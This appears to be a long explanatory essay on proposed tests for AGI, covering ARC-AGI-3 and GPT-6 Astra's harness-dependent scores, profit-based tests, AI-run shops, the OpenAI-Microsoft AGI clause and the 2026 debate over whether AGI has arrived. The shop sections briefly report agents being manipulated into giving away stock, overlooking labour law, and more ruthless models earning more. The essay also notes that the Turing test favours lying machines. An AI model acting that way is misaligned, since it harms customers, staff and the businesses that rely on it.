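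The formula cannot be computed. To find K for an environment, you would have to show that no shorter program produces it. Some shorter programs would still be running when you checked, and you cannot always determine whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided this problem by testing agents on randomly generated programs. When each bit is chosen at random, short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K.

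### A test that can stop at any time

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already proposed a version that an examiner could run. They wanted it to work for a person, an animal, a machine or an extraterrestrial, however clever or slow. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts.

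"Measuring universal intelligence: Towards an anytime intelligence test" (2010) replaces Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. It also restricts the choice of environments. An environment has to respond at once, and the agent's actions have to keep making a difference, because if a bad first move could trap the agent for the rest of the session, the examiner would learn nothing from the remaining time. The environments also have to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random gains nothing on average. The test adapts to the candidate, as some computerised exams do, with harder environments after a success and easier ones after a failure. Complex environments therefore matter more than in Legg and Hutter's formula, and the examiner doesn't waste time on ones that are far too easy or too hard.

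In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and several colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The two scored about the same. Nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, so the test must have missed most of what people can do. It had poor construct validity, even though it was mathematically well founded. One likely reason is that its environments were small and abstract, so people could make little use of what they know about the world.

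### The first ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's own test allows some prior knowledge, but he tried to make that knowledge the same for everyone. He designed the tasks to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes a sense of small numbers and the ideas that objects persist when out of sight, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be inside or next to each other. The tasks use no words or cultural symbols such as arrows.

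Each task in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The candidate must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that a task takes a person about 30 seconds on average. The tasks were much harder for computers. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20%, by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best language models of the next few years did little better. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing.

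ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. People take about five minutes per task. That year's contest strictly limited computing power, and the winner scored 24%. In February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a large commercial model not subject to that limit, reached 84.6%.

Some of this progress was probably skill gained from large amounts of training data. The foundation kept the test questions secret, but they resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and learn from its correct solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that models had at least seen such material. When Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle given as a grid of numbers, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned colours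 or the name of the benchmark. The foundation believes that developers trained models on many such tasks, whether or not they meant to target the benchmark.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practising on the public games helps less.

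Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The human baseline for each level is about the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The system's score for a level is the square of the ratio of the baseline to its own number of actions. If the baseline is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, so a system that finished only the first three, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, would score 25% of six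 fifteenths, or 10%.

A test-taker can therefore succeed at much of the test and still get a low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games. The comparison was even stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

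Squaring the ratio penalises a system that tries everything until something works. A small neural network called StochasticGoose scored 12.58% in a 2025 preview of the games, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). It learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried as many of them as it could, so that it might win by chance. The best language models scored less than 1% on the full benchmark at launch.

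Their scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5% in March 2026. By late July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7% in September. Chollet had said in the spring that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

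### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores on the 55 semi-private games, one from each of two harnesses. Outsiders cannot see these games, but companies' models have to receive them to play. The model used six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The table gives costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
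|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward whatever notes it writes in its replies, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and compacts the history when it gets too long, so that the model can still use its earlier work. Neither harness contains hints about the games.

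Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, an oddity that may explain much of the difference. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons privately and that reasoning is then lost. With the other harness, where little is lost, the level of effort hardly mattered.

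ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust elaborate harnesses. In earlier tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The harness's designers had worked with a few of the public games, so the score partly reflected their own intelligence. The Standard harness avoids this problem and allows a direct comparison between companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the Standard harness.

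OpenAI had argued for the other approach in July, before Astra's release. It found that the official software made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the model's private reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. It had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its complaint seems fair, because a person who forgot every unwritten thought after each move would also do badly.

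Astra's 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The 99.9% seems fairer for judging whether any AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, because the human testers kept their memories and the adapter uses general features that any developer can use. The adapter's main drawback is that outsiders can't see the private reasoning it preserves, so they can't check exactly what Astra remembered.

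With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It planned sequences of moves in its notes, using its own compact, algebra-like shorthand for objects, coordinates and rules. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still separate people from machines after machines could finish the games, but found that the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

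### What saturation leaves open

Some technology executives treated Astra's result as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize, which designed the test, called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In OpenAI's launch announcement, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently the model learned to solve new environments. The foundation had said from the start that saturating the benchmark would not prove that anyone had achieved AGI. Unlike much of life, the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

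A more basic problem is that ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet wanted to measure. His formula divides by both priors and experience, but the benchmark counts only the actions a system takes in a new game. It leaves out the games, puzzles and explanations in the system's training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. If Astra had practised on a million invented games, it could learn the next one quickly for the same reason an experienced gamer can. Keeping the test games secret and different from the public ones reduces this worry, but the history of the first two versions is a reason for caution. The human testers had also played games before, though far fewer than a million.

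The score also excludes thinking, since it counts only actions in the game. At the prices in the table, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. A test that counted money as well as actions would still favour people, although the price of running a model usually falls over time.

The games may also test something other than learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests of this family may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. Models receive each screen as a grid of numbers, while people see a picture. The foundation disagrees, reasoning that if Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on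 one game with the right strategy, it must have been able to read the screen. That is convincing for that game, but the strategy could have included help with reading the screen.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses. The foundation is also considering what its next benchmark should measure, and mentions open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement. Chollet has said that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, a saturated benchmark is only one failed attempt to find such a task, and it's hard to say how many failures would show that AGI has arrived. A test of open-ended innovation would also no longer compare AI with ordinary people, because most of them could not pass it either.

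### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has finite memory and computing power, and it must act in real time and cope with tasks its designers did not foresee. Wang considers these limits essential to intelligence. A system with complete knowledge and unlimited time could look up or calculate the best answer to everything and would not need to adapt.

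Wang's definition rules out the agent that would score highest on Legg and Hutter's formula, because that agent would need infinite computing power. It also supports counting the cost of Astra's thinking. But it isn't a test of AGI, because it doesn't say how much a system must adapt or with how few resources. An examiner could turn it into one by setting limits on time, energy and data, giving people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks, and comparing how much each improves. The result would depend heavily on the limits. A limit of one second per move would favour machines, while a tight limit on energy would favour people, since the brain, by ARC Prize's estimate, uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity on each game.

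In a 2025 overview of the field, Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist who also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, proposed a more specific goal for AGI, an artificial scientist that can form hypotheses, plan experiments and learn from the results. He thinks the main obstacles now are how much data and energy AI systems need. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of scientific work, since a player has to experiment to discover the rules, but a real scientist must also decide which questions are worth asking. An artificial scientist is a very high standard for "human-level" AI, because most people are not scientists.

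Bennett also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. He argues that how simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language it is written in, and that a learner should prefer the "weakest" hypothesis, the one that fits the evidence while ruling out as little as possible, to the simplest. In his experiments on binary arithmetic, learners that chose the weakest hypothesis generalised correctly between 1.1 and 5 times as often as those that chose the shortest. Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, but if the result holds more widely, an emphasis on simple explanations may not be the best way to recognise a good learner.

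### Can any procedure certify AGI?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no test can certify AGI in general. He argues partly that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the range of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. He also claims to prove that even then, no computable procedure can certify AGI without error, and that an AI could not certify itself either.

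The proof resembles Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. A program could first carry out a long calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, behave like an AGI from then on. Certifying this program as an AGI requires knowing whether the calculation will finish, which no general method can determine for every program. The theorem assumes that AGI depends only on a system's behaviour, and that some programs have it and others don't. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the theorem rules out only a procedure that judges every possible program correctly.

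No practical test needs to do that. An examiner wants to judge one system, can set a time limit, and accepts a small risk of error. The imaginary program would fail if it did not answer in time. If a system completes 950 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a long list, its success rate on the whole list is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Doctors use the results of medical trials even though those results are not certain either.

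Majumdar also warns that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict. The risk depends on the kind of change. If the examiner replaces 1% of the tasks, an average score can move by at most one percentage point, so a system that passed comfortably would still pass. But a slight change to every task could sharply lower a system's score, as enlarging the ARC-AGI grids did for some models. An examiner can check for this by rewording questions, changing the layout and repeating the test.

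Specifying the resources a system may use matters just as much. On the same games, Astra scored 62.7% under one set of memory rules and 99.9% under another, so a certificate based on either result would have to include the rules that applied.

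## Can profits or a contract settle whether AGI exists?

All the tests described so far need somebody to choose the tasks and mark the answers. A financial test seems to avoid both problems, because customers decide what is worth paying for and an accountant can check the total. Some proposals therefore set a dollar threshold for AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft went further and made AGI a condition in a contract, so that reaching it would have changed who had rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue.

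### Suleyman's Modern Turing Test

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test in 2023 in which an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), the system must think of an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. This would require it to set goals, plan and carry out a long series of steps, whereas a short chat with a judge requires little of this.

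Suleyman calls the ability "artificial capable intelligence". The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports his prediction that AI would create and sell products on its own within two years. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still called this ability the next big milestone on the way to AGI, and that he specified the agent must make the money legally. He does not claim that an agent that passed the test would be an AGI.

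Even a pass mark in dollars can be ambiguous. An agent that turns $100,000 into $1 million has made a profit of $900,000, but The Decoder describes the goal as a profit of $1 million. A business can also have sales of $1 million and lose money. The deadline matters too. Hackaday (2023) suggested that a spreadsheet script could pass by picking mutual funds, given enough time. At a return of 7% a year, that would take about 34 years. Suleyman's original limit of a few months rules this out, but his shorter wording of 2026 has no deadline. Hackaday also objected that most people would fail the test, but most people would also fail Nilsson's full list of jobs.

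An agent could succeed by luck. If it stakes the whole $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one, it has a 10% chance of ending with $1 million, and a developer who ran 20 such agents would have an 88% chance of at least one success. An agent that doesn't gamble could also get lucky if its product happened to become fashionable. An examiner would need to count every attempt, including the failures, and ask for repeated successes. The gambling agent would have a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding three times in a row.

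Repeating the test doesn't remove the effect of market conditions, which can help or hurt every attempt at once. An agent selling face masks in the spring of 2020 would have had a much easier time than one selling them three years later. The test could also get harder as capable agents became common, even if none of them became less intelligent. One agent might make a fortune from a good product, but a thousand equally capable agents would undercut each other until little profit was left.

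Human help can inflate the result, as it can in Nilsson's test. For example, an engineer at the factory might fix a bad design. An examiner could correct for much of this by charging the agent the market rate for all human help.

### AI agents that run shops

Nobody appears to have published a full attempt at Suleyman's test. The closest trials involve Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs staff restocked it for an hourly fee, but the agent could ask them questions for free.

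The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. Anthropic's employees talked it into discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind.

Later that year, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks had become rare. Newer models ran the shop, and they could see what they had paid for each item and had to research prices before quoting one. But part of the improvement came from customers beginning to tire of pressing for discounts. People still approved purchases, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. One agent was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The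 business also remained easy to exploit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers and manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Suleyman's test starts with the same sum, but Luna has to run a physical shop with human staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. After five months a little over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. Revenue was about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even,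 according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

The true loss is probably larger. The balance fell by about $40,000 while $20,000 came in, so the shop spent about $60,000 from its budget. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month. Five months' rent and the roughly $20,000 bill for using Claude come to about $57,500. That would leave about $2,500 for stock, decoration and two employees' wages, so Andon Labs presumably pays some of these costs separately. Anyone using profit as a test for AGI would have to decide which costs to count.

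It's also hard to say how much of the work Luna does. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer, and etailment reports that the company has stepped in several times because Luna overlooked labour law. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Some of the shop's problems seem to be Luna's fault, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But nobody gave a human manager the same premises and budget for comparison, and many new shops run by people also lose money.

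Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says the café was still unprofitable in November, after an upgrade to a newer OpenAI model. The agent in charge stopped ordering fresh food because unsold pastries were going to waste, and customers who came for lunch walked out.

A test based on profit may also reward the wrong qualities. Luna is lenient with its staff and issued no warnings for 27 late arrivals. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, approves of this but told reporters that more ruthless models had earned more in tests. A ranking by profit would put those models first even if they were no more intelligent, just as the Turing test favours machines that lie.

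### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The idea goes back to Nilsson's employment test, but "outperform" is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably", and the Charter doesn't list any jobs or say whether "most" refers to job titles, workers or wages. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That standard would be much easier to meet, because it excludes manual work and only requires matching human performance.

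This vagueness began to matter legally in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license it some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. The software developer Simon Willison traces what followed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). By 2023 OpenAI was saying publicly that its six-member nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, as VentureBeat reported. The exclusion was originally meant to prevent commercial use of a potentially powerful technology, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder.

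OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. There was some protection against this, because the board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission and most directors were supposed to hold no shares in the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that leaving such a specific question to a board was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. Even so, directors without shares might want to free their organisation from obligations to its biggest investor. Microsoft would have had the opposite bias if it had been the one to decide, since it would have lost rights by agreeing that AGI had arrived. DAF-AGI, a method for auditing AGI definitions, also checks who certifies the result.

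### The reported $100 billion threshold

The companies have not published the full agreement. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement included a financial condition, citing documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's. If that is right, the ability to generate those profits was necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

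The figure came from a cap on investors' earnings, which has nothing to do with intelligence. The threshold presumably protected investors from losing their rights before OpenAI had paid them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could have taken years to reach the threshold however capable its systems became.

Profit depends on prices and market power as well as on what a system can do. Suppose two companies build identical AGIs. The first has no competitors, earns $20 billion a year and reaches the $100 billion threshold in five years, while the second has several competitors, earns $1 billion a year and takes a century. A laboratory that gave its AGI away would never reach the threshold.

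A company can also earn $100 billion without building anything like AGI. Apple makes about that much profit a year, largely by selling phones. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* objects that AGI is a technical term and that a profit target has replaced its meaning. The reported requirement to outperform humans at most valuable work would have kept a merely profitable product from qualifying, but an AGI that earned too little would still not have qualified.

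### An expert panel, then fixed dates

The companies' new agreement of 28 October 2025, described in OpenAI (2025), still let OpenAI declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Verification would have ended this revenue share, saving OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of later revenue, apart from any payments it still owed.

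The panel addressed the complaint that OpenAI was judging its own work, but OpenAI's announcement named no members and gave no criteria. The technology commentator Siegler asked how experts could define AGI when the companies could not. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed. So a definition existed, but the companies didn't say what it was or whether it still included the $100 billion. If the panel had used the Charter's wording, its members would have had to decide for themselves which work counts and what "most" means, and two equally honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts.

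There was never a verdict, because the companies revised the agreement again on 27 April 2026. The table compares the terms OpenAI announced in October with those Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced in April.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
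| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says the revenue payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone. They are very likely right, at least about the payments and the exclusive licence, but they are inferring this from a summary of a private contract.

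### Does a contract need a true definition?

A lawyer could reasonably say that most of these criticisms don't matter for a contract. A contract needs a trigger that both sides can recognise, and the trigger need not rest on a correct theory of intelligence. Some crop insurance pays out when a weather station records too little rain, even if the farmer's own field got plenty. Both parties accept the occasional mismatch because using the station's reading saves them from arguing about every field. Similarly, $100 billion could be a sensible point at which to end an investor's rights, whether or not reaching it shows that AGI exists.

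This is a good defence of using money in a contract, but it means that outsiders would learn little about AGI from the trigger. The reported wording also required a forecast of future sales, prices and costs, because it referred to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits. It would have been far easier to check whether OpenAI had already earned the money, and easier still to check whether a set date had passed.

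Whether a clear trigger is enough depends on its purpose. The companies can use any event they both accept to divide revenue. But if the original aim was to keep AGI out of commercial use, the trigger had to go off when AGI actually arrived. The companies had largely given up that aim by October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI. Under the April terms, Microsoft would apparently have a licence to any AGI that OpenAI released as a product in 2031.

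## Do the tests agree on whether AGI has already arrived?

In 2026 several prominent people said that AGI already exists, but hardly any of them named a test that a system had passed. No expert panel ever had to rule on the question under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

### The claims of 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than later computers, but it was already general.

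In the spring of 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a billion-dollar company. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’*, he had in mind something like an app that becomes an instant success. He conceded that many people use such apps for a couple of months and then stop, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Huang accepted Fridman's definition, but his example covers starting a company and leaves out growing and running one. The AI agents that have run shops have mostly lost money.

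Semafor noted in April that the physicist who invented the term, presumably Gubrud, had also said AGI was here. At the time, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The investor Marc Andreessen told another podcaster, Joe Rogan, that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 were "as smart as a person". According to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, his evidence was that 99% of the time they gave him better answers than almost any expert he could ask. This is at least a rough test, in which Andreessen judges the models against experts, but the only task is answering his questions.

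*AGI is Here* makes a more modest version of the claim. The post is by someone who uses AI models to write code every day and delegates more to them than to a junior engineer. It calls the models "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label. By this standard, they don't need to have solved continuous learning or to control a robot.

On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that when reporters pressed him, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's launch page doesn't call Astra an AGI. Brockman also didn't apply the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which would have required evidence that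 Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Three days later Huang posted "AGI has arrived", this time without defining it. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case that AGI has arrived predates Astra. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in a commentary in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. They used a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

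They then rejected several common requirements. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they think a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people. No person knows everything. As Chen put it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

Their evidence comes in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an international olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, not by looking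 inside their heads, and no single test is decisive.

Chen and his colleagues don't offer an operational definition. They say there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can still recognise clear cases, since people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. This approach is less helpful for a system that gets full marks in mathematics but has no lasting memory, because reasonable people disagree about such cases.

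They also answered a series of objections:

- Language models have no bodies. Neither would an alien who talked to us by radio, and people would still call it intelligent. Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence.
- They don't set their own goals. The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers every question correctly but only when asked, would still be intelligent.
- They need far more data than a child. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.
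- They make things up. People also have false memories and state them confidently.

Many of the philosophers who discussed these replies in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the starting definition refers to the tasks a human can do, some of which involve moving and handling things. It is odd to adopt that definition and then call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. The chess reply shows that slow learners can end up just as skilled, but a system that takes ten years to learn each new job is hardly general in Nilsson's sense.

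Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. Shoppers can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store was grown, but not if they know that someone has been making convincing imitations. In the same way, he argued, good answers from a person are better evidence of intelligence than the same answers from a computer that engineers built to produce them. When asked whether any performance could change his mind, he said that output alone could not. His objection is sound as a point about whether machines think as people do, but it matters less if AGI is defined as an ability, because output can show what a system is able to do even if it doesn't show how the system does it.

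In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the statistical prediction of text is enough to explain what language models do, so we need not infer intelligence. He would accept that a system was AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. But no computer program could meet that condition, because its code, data and inputs always account for what it does. The original Lovelace test has the same problem. And if neuroscientists explained every step in a human brain, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

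*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and his colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same, but it objects more to the question they ask than to their answer.

### Facts and words

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues mainly that high benchmark scores do not show flexible competence, and that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the definition.

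To support the first charge, they cite a study of medical AI in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions, which suggests that they weren't reasoning from the information. In another study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare this to a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even ones they hadn't seen before, though nobody thinks the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

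Their economic evidence is weaker because it depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Some of their claims about ability have also dated quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen sharply since they wrote that models struggle with long tasks, though even the best model still fails at more than half of the projects.

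The second charge is about history, and the record is mixed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that defining it by economically useful work came later. But Gubrud, using the term in 1997, described machines that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation. Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, only a few years after Legg suggested the term to Goertzel, so an economic standard is about as old as the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a better case against treating strong benchmark scores as enough for AGI, since none of those early writers proposed that.

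Part of the dispute is factual. The two sides disagree about how well models cope with problems unlike those in their training data, and researchers can test this by writing new problems. They also disagree about what recent mathematical results show. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models which solved some of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős did so mostly by searching and recombining known techniques. Mathematicians can check this by examining the proofs, although they may not agree on how much recombination counts as a new idea.

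The two sides also disagree about what AGI requires, which no experiment could settle. Both accept that language models do not form independent goals. Chen and his colleagues say that intelligence doesn't require such goals, whereas Quattrociocchi and colleagues include "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original criteria for AGI. Both also accept that models make confident mistakes, but disagree about how reliable an AGI must be.

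### Comparing Astra with the historical tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared the model with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The tests include some that rarely come up in public debate, such as the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which a machine has to pass any test that an examiner can build from the objects in a room.

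Astra had been scored on many tests, including OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use (72.6%), and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (57.2% with tools). But nobody had directly evaluated it on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. A newer model would probably do at least as well, unless its developers had trained it to admit that it is an AI.

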